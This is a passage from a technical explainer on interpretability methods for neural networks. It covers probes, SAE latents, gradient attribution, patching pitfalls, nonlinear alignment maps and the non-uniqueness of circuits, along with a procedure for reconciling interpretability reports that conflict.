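$$v = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(h, s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}\,(w \cdot \bar u)$$

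be the change in the whole activation that normally accompanies the edit's change in the score. Then

$$\rho - \alpha = \underbrace{(\rho - v \cdot \gamma)}_{\text{Stein residual}} + \underbrace{(v - \bar u) \cdot \gamma}_{\text{omitted variable}} - \underbrace{\mathbb E\left[(\Delta - \bar u) \cdot (\nabla F - \gamma)\right]}_{\text{edit–gradient covariance}} .$$

| Term | What it compares | Example |
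|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | The slope across inputs with the sensitivity at each input | The output rises from 0 to 1 between two observed activations but is flat at both |
| Omitted variable | What normally changes along with the score and what the edit changes | $a = b$ on all inputs, the output is $b$, and the edit changes only $a$ |
| Edit–gradient covariance | The average effect with the average edit times the average sensitivity | The output is sensitive to a latent only on the few inputs where the latent is active |

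In the omitted-variable example, adding $(1,0)$ gives $\rho = 1$ and $\alpha = 0$. A probe on $a$ predicts the output perfectly, but changing $a$ alone has no effect on the output. The covariance term matters if, for example, a latent has the value 1 on 1 per cent of inputs and the output has a sensitivity of 1 to it only on those inputs. Ablating the latent then has an average effect of $-0.01$, but the product of the average edit and the average sensitivity is $-0.0001$. The covariance is zero for steering because steering makes the same edit on every input.

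Guo and colleagues measured the gap with SAEs for GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, on tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. For latents selected by a statistical importance test, the attribution was typically 2.8 to 4.6 per cent as large as the probe's slope. Attributions matched the effects of small steering steps almost exactly, as expected from the definition of a derivative. For steering at five times a latent's largest observed activation, most attributions were wrong by more than half.

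Ablations are a harder test because the analyst doesn't choose the size of the step. Among ablations that changed the output, gradients predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, compared with 17 to 35 per cent for probes. The probes' figures are below 50 per cent partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probes read only the last token, and many of the latents were active only on earlier ones. Gradients reduced the average size of the error by only 11 to 30 per cent.

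The prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak" was chosen as an illustration after the main analysis. Ablating the latent ranked first in the importance test barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

### Patching through a dormant path

An edit can have exactly the predicted effect even if the network normally produces its answer in another way. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can happen when an analyst patches along a single direction. They combine two perpendicular directions:

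$$v = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\left(v_{\text{disconnected}} + v_{\text{dormant}}\right).$$

The activation along the disconnected direction differs between the two inputs, but it has no effect on anything later in the network. The dormant direction can change the output, but the activation along it is the same for both inputs.

For example, suppose a component of some other small network has the activation $(a, 0)$, and the output is

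$$y = a + 2h_2 ,$$

where $a$ reaches the output by a separate route and $h_2$ is the component's second entry. On natural inputs $h_2$ is zero, so the component contributes nothing. An analyst now patches from an input with $a = 1$ into one with $a = 0$, along $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The patch adds $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ to the component, and the output changes from 0 to 1, as if the component had told the network that $a$ was 1.

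The gradient for this component is $(0, 2)$, so the attribution of the patch is 1. This matches the effect the analyst observes, so the gradient doesn't reveal the error. Patching the whole component does, because inserting $(1, 0)$ leaves the output at 0.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in a language model doing the task from Mahale's study, in which the model must name the person who receives something. Patching along the direction made it look as if one feedforward layer encoded the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing. They found similar directions for factual recall. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the layer really contains two signals that normally cancel and that the patch separates them, because their results suggest that such directions exist in nearly every feedforward layer between two components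 that exchange a feature.

They still accept patching along a direction in some cases. For the same task, they found a direction in the residual stream that also encoded the order of the names, and further experiments on the model's components confirmed that the model used it.

### Redundant paths

Ablation can make the opposite mistake and miss a feature that the network uses. The Dead Salmons researchers give an example with an input $X$ of 0 or 1, two internal units that both copy it, and an output that is 1 if either unit is 1:

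$$A = X, \qquad B = X, \qquad Y = A \text{ or } B .$$

Setting only $A$ or only $B$ to zero never changes the output, because the other unit still carries the value. An analyst who ablates one unit at a time concludes that neither matters, but if she ablates both, the output is always 0.

Setting $A$ to 1 when $X$ is 0 also reveals $A$'s influence, because $Y$ becomes 1. But this edit makes $A$ and $B$ differ, which never happens naturally, and such edits can also activate a dormant path. In a real model, the second path may be hard to find, since some components become active only after an analyst ablates another.

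### Flexible alignment maps

Some researchers use interventions to test whether a network follows a whole algorithm. They look for an alignment map $\phi$, an invertible function that converts the activation to new coordinates and assigns some of them to each of the algorithm's variables. To test the map, they replace a variable's coordinates on one input with those from another input, convert back with $\phi^{-1}$ and run the rest of the network. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

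The map is usually linear, but the definition doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be aligned with any network that solves that task. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs give different activations in every layer, and that every output is reachable from every layer. The network must also have enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.

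The toy network shows how a map can supply the missing computation. Suppose the later layers output the exclusive-or of $a$ and $b$, while the layer under study still holds $(a, b)$. An analyst claims that this layer has already computed the exclusive-or, $c$. She chooses

$$\phi(a, b) = (a + b - 2ab,\; b) = (c, b),$$

which is invertible on the four inputs. Swapping in a new value $c'$ and converting back gives $(c' + b - 2c'b,\; b)$, and the later layers turn this into exactly $c'$. The accuracy is 100 per cent, but the map computed the exclusive-or, not the layer. Without the map, swapping the first entry of $(1,1)$ into $(0,0)$ gives $(1,0)$ and an output of 1, where the claim predicts 0.

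This is the decoder-class problem in a causal method, because the result again depends on which functions the analyst allows.

Sutter and colleagues tested the effect on a small network that decides whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal. With linear maps, accuracy dropped in the third layer, which suggested that the intermediate results were available only in earlier layers. The drop disappeared with flexible nonlinear maps, which also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

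Flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on the task of naming the recipient, even in Pythia models with random weights. The theorem doesn't cover these models, because they can't do the task. It also guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training will find it. In the experiment with pairs of vectors, accuracy for one of the three algorithms stayed at about 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too simple.

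The complexity needed for an accurate map still gave some information about training. For the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training progressed, and linear maps came close only for the fully trained model. An analyst can see this pattern only by running the same range of maps on trained and untrained versions of the model. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers have already borrowed control tasks from probing for such tests, but Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

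## Comparing measurements that disagree

Two reports about the same network can conflict because one is wrong, because the researchers asked different questions, or because their evidence fits several answers. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which proposed the null-network test, also gives a framework for telling these cases apart.

### Questions, explanations and errors

The framework treats an explanation as a simplified model that stands in for the network when someone asks a question about it. Three choices define a measurement:

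- the questions, with a distribution $\mu$ that sets how much each one counts
- the set $\mathcal E$ of explanations that the analyst allows, such as all linear probes
- the measure of error $D$, which compares an explanation's answer with the network's.

If $q(N)$ is the network's answer to question $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer from explanation $e$, the average error of that explanation is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb E_{q \sim \mu}\left[D\big(q(N),\, S_e(q)\big)\right].$$

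Several familiar scores are special cases. Probe accuracy uses questions about the labels of ordinary inputs, linear functions as explanations, and the share of wrong labels as the error. Interchange-intervention accuracy is $1 - L_\mu$ when each question is about the output after swapping activations.

No choice of questions is right for every purpose, but once an analyst has made all three choices, the network determines which explanation has the lowest error. Two measurements therefore conflict only if they answer the same questions. If one analyst asks whether French can be read from a layer and another asks whether the output depends on that information, "yes" and "no" can both be correct.

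An analyst fits a probe for French to classify whether a sentence is French. An SAE latent labelled "French" comes from training that optimizes for a sparse reconstruction of the activation, and its label describes when the latent is active. To compare the two, she has to use both to answer the same question. The table does this for the toy network, using the three-direction dictionary in which the latent for $a$ is active only on French statements.

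| Shared question | Probe for French | Latent labelled "French" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence French? | Right on 4 of 4 inputs | Right on 3 of 4 |
| Is the sentence a French statement? | Right on 3 of 4 | Right on 4 of 4 |
| What does adding its direction do to the output? | Same as the latent | Same as the probe |

Which one is better depends on the question, and on the last question they can't disagree because both have the direction $(1,0)$.

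### Four sources of disagreement

Two measurements can disagree for several reasons, even when they are used to answer the same questions. *Dead Salmons* distinguishes four kinds of failure, each with its own remedy.

Estimation error comes from limited data or from chance in the procedure, such as the seed. Suppose two teams test the same kind of probe on 50 sentences each and report accuracies of 78 and 84 per cent. If the true accuracy is about 80 per cent, the standard error is 5.7 points for each figure and 8 points for their difference, so the 6-point gap could easily be chance. With 2,000 sentences each, the same gap would be almost five standard errors. The remedy is more data, repeated runs and a stated margin of error.

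More data doesn't help with misspecification, where even the best explanation in the allowed set fits poorly. Suppose two analysts use a linear threshold to look for the exclusive-or in the toy network. One finds that it is true when $a + b > \tfrac12$, and the other that it is true when $a + b < \tfrac32$. Their directions are opposite, yet each rule is right on three of the four inputs, and no linear threshold does better. If both analysts reported their remaining error, they would see that the allowed set is too narrow. Adding the product $ab$ as an input resolves the disagreement, because a linear threshold can then compute the exclusive-or exactly.

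A measurement is identifiable if only one allowed explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the analyst has agreed to ignore, such as the order of an SAE's latents. The direction for French isn't identifiable on the corpus where $a = b$, because one analyst can report that it lies along $(1,0)$ and another that it lies along $(0,1)$, and both probes fit the corpus perfectly. *Dead Salmons* calls this underspecification and recommends restricting the set of explanations. But a restriction can give a unique answer that is still wrong, as the smallest-norm probe did on this corpus. Adding a French statement to the data is better here, because the two probes make different predictions for it.

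The last kind of failure is a claim that doesn't match what was measured. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a clear example from Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. This measures a preference between two options, but an analyst could easily conclude that the selected neurons store facts about capitals.

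But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The values hardly changed between questions. Their typical deviation was 0.12, compared with a typical size of 2.53. The model needed this nearly constant signal, but Yavuz found no evidence that it carried information about any particular city. Both interventions gave correct results. Researchers can either claim only that the model depends on the neurons, or use the replacement test when the claim is about their content.

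### Counting every explanation of a small network

Large networks have too many possible explanations to check. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies networks small enough for a complete search. Its main example has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and it computes exclusive-or perfectly.

The researchers tested two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they looked for a part of the network that does the task on its own, then interpreted its neurons. They ran every possible sub-network by itself and kept those with perfect accuracy. For each one, they went through the neurons layer by layer and listed every logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted each neuron's activations and inputs.

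The algorithm-first strategy starts with a formula, such as "$a$ or $b$, and not both", and looks for neurons that hold its intermediate steps. The researchers tried two formulas, searched all groups of neurons and tested each placement of these steps by swapping activations between inputs. They kept only placements with an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent.

| What they counted | Result |
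|---|---|
| Sub-networks that compute the exclusive-or perfectly | 85 |
| Consistent interpretations per sub-network, on average | 535.8 |
| Formulas with at least one perfect placement | 2 of the 2 tested |
| Perfect placements, leaving out those that a broader one covers | 159 |

The circuit-first strategy produced about 45,500 explanations of one tiny network. This count is partly inflated, since a working circuit and the same circuit with a spare connection count as two explanations. It is also incomplete, because the search did not cover gates spread over several neurons. The algorithm-first result is harder to dismiss, because two different formulas passed the same causal test in the same network.

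Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the other strategy. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

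They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and searched its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, it can be joined to each of these, so the whole network has at least 3,209.

These results don't show how common the problem is in language models, but Yavuz found a similar problem in them on a smaller scale. The experiment used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and then to Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model only has to answer the first step, such as naming the film's main character. The model then usually preferred the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final one ("Scar").

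Because 12 neurons have only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all. The full group changed the preferred answer for 28 questions across three models. For 17 of those questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone. For these separate subsets, Yavuz compared only the scores of the two answers and didn't check what the model would write. Part of the effect was general disruption, because values from an unrelated two-step question often lowered the correct answer's score too.

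### Stricter criteria, richer interventions or several answers

One response is to set stricter criteria for explanations. Simplicity was not enough in experiments by Méloux and colleagues, where choosing the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify each part it leaves out. *Certified Circuits* (2026) adds a stability requirement, with guarantees about what happens to a circuit when the dataset used to find it changes. This would remove some unreliable circuits, but more than one stable circuit could remain.

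Another response is to run more tests on the network. *Dead Salmons* applies this to the earlier example of two units that copy the input, $A = X$ and $B = X$, with the output $Y = A \text{ or } B$. A circuit can contain neither unit, one of them or both, and the units outside it are set to zero.

| Circuit | Output on ordinary inputs | Output when $X = 0$ and $A$ is forced to 1 | Output when $X = 0$ and $B$ is forced to 1 |
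|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ only | $X$ | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| $B$ only | $X$ | 0 (wrong) | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | $X$ | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits pass on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$, which there is no fair way to break because the two units are interchangeable. Only the circuit with both units also passes the two interventions. In general, adding a test can only reduce the number of explanations that pass every test, so an analyst can't make an answer identifiable by removing tests.

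*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment on mice. When neuroscientists briefly silenced a movement-planning area in one half of the brain, its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced the area in both halves, its activity did not recover in time for the movement. Both results were needed to show that each half can keep the plan and restore it in the other. In a large network, though, researchers may not know which parts to change together.

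Researchers can also accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. They also mention a reply to Makelov and colleagues' work on dormant paths. The reply argued that an explanation can misdescribe the mechanism and still be useful for predicting and controlling the model.

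The comparison with physics is limited because the two formulations predict the same result for every experiment, whereas the circuits "$A$ only" and "$B$ only" predict different results when someone changes $A$. A user who will never change $A$ can reasonably accept both circuits, but one who plans to edit the network cannot.

### Levels of agreement

The table lists five levels at which two results can agree, each with an example of two results that agree at that level but differ at another.

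| Level | Agreement means | Example of agreement at this level only |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | The vectors point nearly the same way | The probe and the latent above share $(1,0)$ but disagree about French questions |
| Subspace | The vectors span the same space | Two pairs of axes in one plane, rotated by 45 degrees |
| Predictions on inputs | Both give the same answer on each input | Where $a = b$, probes along $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ |
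| Effect of interventions | Both edits change the output equally | If the output is $a$, adding $(1,0)$ or $(1,1)$ raises it by 1, but only the second also changes $b$ |
| Final claim | Both lead to the same statement | Two circuits "mainly in early layers" that share few connections |

Experiments on circuits show why researchers need to check more than one level. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a simple copying task. The task varied only in how common the copied tokens were in the models' training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, which could suggest that the models process the two kinds of token differently.

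But connections found only with rare tokens also improved performance on common ones, and connections found only with common tokens improved performance on rare ones. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most conditions were enough to achieve at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens also worked. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow two separate rules. The circuits in those transformers differed in function as well as structure.

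Mahale found that the GPT-2 circuits in his multiverse differed in both function and structure. As described earlier, they failed to do the same job, and the median pair shared only 4 per cent of its connections. His results may differ from those of Makou and colleagues because of the study designs. Makou and colleagues used one discovery algorithm and varied the input tokens, while Mahale varied the discovery procedure itself. The models and tasks also differed. In either study, the researchers couldn't have told from the low overlap alone whether two circuits did the same job.

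Agreement on the final claim does not guarantee similar circuits. In Mahale's data, about 27 per cent of pairs led to the same claim, but only 1 per cent had circuits that overlapped by more than 80 per cent.

Behaviour is even weaker evidence of internal structure when the networks themselves differ. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks that track with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. The smallest group of units that passed a fixed causal test had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in the remaining one.

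An intervention's effect can depend on how the researcher disturbs the system. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts song immediately, but song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. Temporary silencing also disturbs other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced region. Hu and colleagues therefore distinguish causal relevance, meaning that changing a part changes the behaviour, from causal role, meaning what the part does. Two researchers can agree that a latent affects refusals and still disagree about whether it detects harmful requests or triggers the refusal itself.

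Measurements need to agree on the specific thing being claimed. Matching predictions on new inputs are enough to support a claim about a detector, but a claim about a direction needs more than finding the same subspace with different seeds, which sometimes happens. Hu and colleagues suggest looking for the level of description at which results stay the same across models and training runs, because the algorithm sometimes remains similar when the components that implement it change.

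### Comparing by usefulness

Researchers can also compare how well each decomposition serves a purpose, instead of asking which one is correct. One common purpose is steering, and many people expect latents with clear descriptions to be good for it because they can use the descriptions to choose what to add.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this with 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six levels of sparsity for each of three language models. Their interpretability score was similar to the detection score described earlier, but counted the share of correct predictions. To measure steering, they added latents' directions to the model's activations while it answered instructions. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the intended concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering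 score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that fails on any one gets a low score.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs ranked the same way} - \text{pairs ranked in opposite ways}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The result was 0.298. If there are no ties, this means that the more interpretable SAE also steered better in about 65 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

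The relation seemed to depend on sparsity. Tau was 0.54 with about 50 active latents per token and $-0.22$ with about 520. Each figure comes from only 15 SAEs, however, and only the first was clearly different from zero.

Wang and colleagues then selected the latents that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. On Gemma 2 2B, this raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33. The tau between interpretability and this improvement was $-0.07$, so they conclude that the link disappears for the latents that steer best.

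That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, because the measurement used the percentage gain instead of the final score. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.1 to 0.2 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.2 to 0.4. Both gain 100 per cent, so interpretability doesn't predict the gain, but the more interpretable SAE still steers twice as well.

The toy network shows why the two rankings can differ. Suppose its output is $a$. A latent for $b$ has a perfect description, "question", but steering with it does not change the output. A latent that responds to $a + b$ is harder to describe, but adding its direction, $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, raises the output by 0.71. The first latent is more useful for learning what the layer contains, and the second for changing the output.

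The same applies to comparisons between SAEs and other methods. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) notes that SAEs have often done worse than supervised methods on tasks specified in advance, but cites an argument that they are good at finding concepts nobody had thought to look for. A benchmark with a fixed list of concepts can't measure that ability.

### A procedure for two conflicting reports

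The following procedure for resolving such conflicts combines the reporting steps from *Dead Salmons* with the matched comparisons of probes and SAEs and the intervention checks from earlier sections. No single source sets out a complete procedure.

Suppose the toy network's output is $a$. One analyst fits a linear probe on the corpus where $a = b$ and reports that the layer represents French along $(1,1)$. Another trains the three-direction SAE on all four inputs and finds that its "French" latent is inactive on French questions, so she reports that the layer represents French only in statements.

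1. **Align the question.** The analysts agree on two questions: whether a sentence is French, and how the output changes if only the language changes. They give the four inputs equal weight.

2. **Match the data and supervision.** Both use all four inputs and the same labels. The probe's weights become $(1,0)$. The SAE had no labels before, so its analyst now fits a small classifier to its latents. The "French" latent alone is right on three inputs out of four, and adding the conjunction latent makes the classifier right on all four. Her original claim was true of one latent but not of the layer.

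3. **Test both against nulls.** As the earlier null-network example showed, a linear probe can read French perfectly even after random mixing. A dictionary with three latents can also still give each non-zero activation its own latent. Neither analyst can therefore say that training made French readable.

4. **Compare on held-out inputs and interventions.** The original probe outputs 0.5 on a French statement, which it had never seen, and its direction changes $b$ as well as $a$. It fails both questions. The new probe's direction turns a French question, $(1,1)$, into a question in another language, $(0,1)$. The SAE can make the same edit by replacing the conjunction latent with the "question" latent. In both cases the output falls from 1 to 0. With a real model, the analysts should use texts and edits that neither of them used for fitting.

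5. **Report every answer that survives.** Two remain. French may be one unit, or the layer may have separate units for French statements and French questions. They agree on all the predictions and edits tested, so the analysts should report both.

If the fourth step rules out every answer, the set of allowed explanations is probably too narrow. If two of the remaining answers predict different results for some further intervention, that intervention is the best next experiment. The procedure is for testing claims, and *Dead Salmons* exempts exploratory work meant to generate them.

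### Realist and pragmatic views

Whether the two remaining answers are a problem depends partly on what one thinks a feature is. Realists think the network has its own features, which researchers try to discover. Pragmatists think features are part of a description of the network, which researchers judge by what it allows them to do.

| | Realist view | Pragmatic view |
|---|---|---|
| Held by | Ayonrinde and Jaburi | Williams and colleagues; *Dead Salmons* |
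| A feature is | A variable in the network's own computation | A part of a useful description |
| A good explanation | Matches the network's internal steps | Supports prediction and intervention for a stated purpose |
| Several explanations fit | The evidence is still incomplete | Different ones may suit different purposes |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists first had to posit to explain what they saw. They argue that a network that generalises has learned some structure from its data, and that there is a unique ideal explanation, which would describe this structure.

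An explanation of a network can be faithful in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match. For example, "$a$ or $b$, and not both" and "$a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$" always give the same answer, but a network might follow the steps of only one.

The experiments by Méloux and colleagues make this hard to apply, because two formulas passed a test of the intermediate steps in one network. A realist can reply that the test was too weak. *Dead Salmons* accepts that reply and concludes that anyone who claims to have found the true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the others.

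*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) questions the realist reading of SAE latents. If latents were the model's basic concepts, related ones should be connected systematically across layers. The paper finds no such systematic connection and suggests that latents may capture only patterns specific to one layer. This counts against treating latents as the network's features, but not against realism in general, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't assume that an SAE finds the right variables.

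Williams and colleagues find the realist assumption in the field's language, such as the aim of "carving neural networks at their joints", and argue that it affects how researchers interpret their results. Feature splitting looks like a defect if there is one correct level of detail, but not if a coarse and a fine description can both be useful.

Pragmatists still need evidence that a description is useful. *Dead Salmons* warns that a usefulness benchmark, like any other test, can give false positives if it lacks a null comparison. The results on steering also suggest that a description can be useful for one purpose and poor for another.

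In the worked example, a pragmatist who wants to detect French would choose the single unit because it is simpler, but might use the two separate units to study how the model handles questions. A realist would want to know whether any later part of the network responds to French questions in a way that can't be explained by its separate responses to French and to questions. No part of the toy network does, because its output is $a$, and this gives her a reason to prefer the single unit. In a language model, she would have to search the later layers for such a response.
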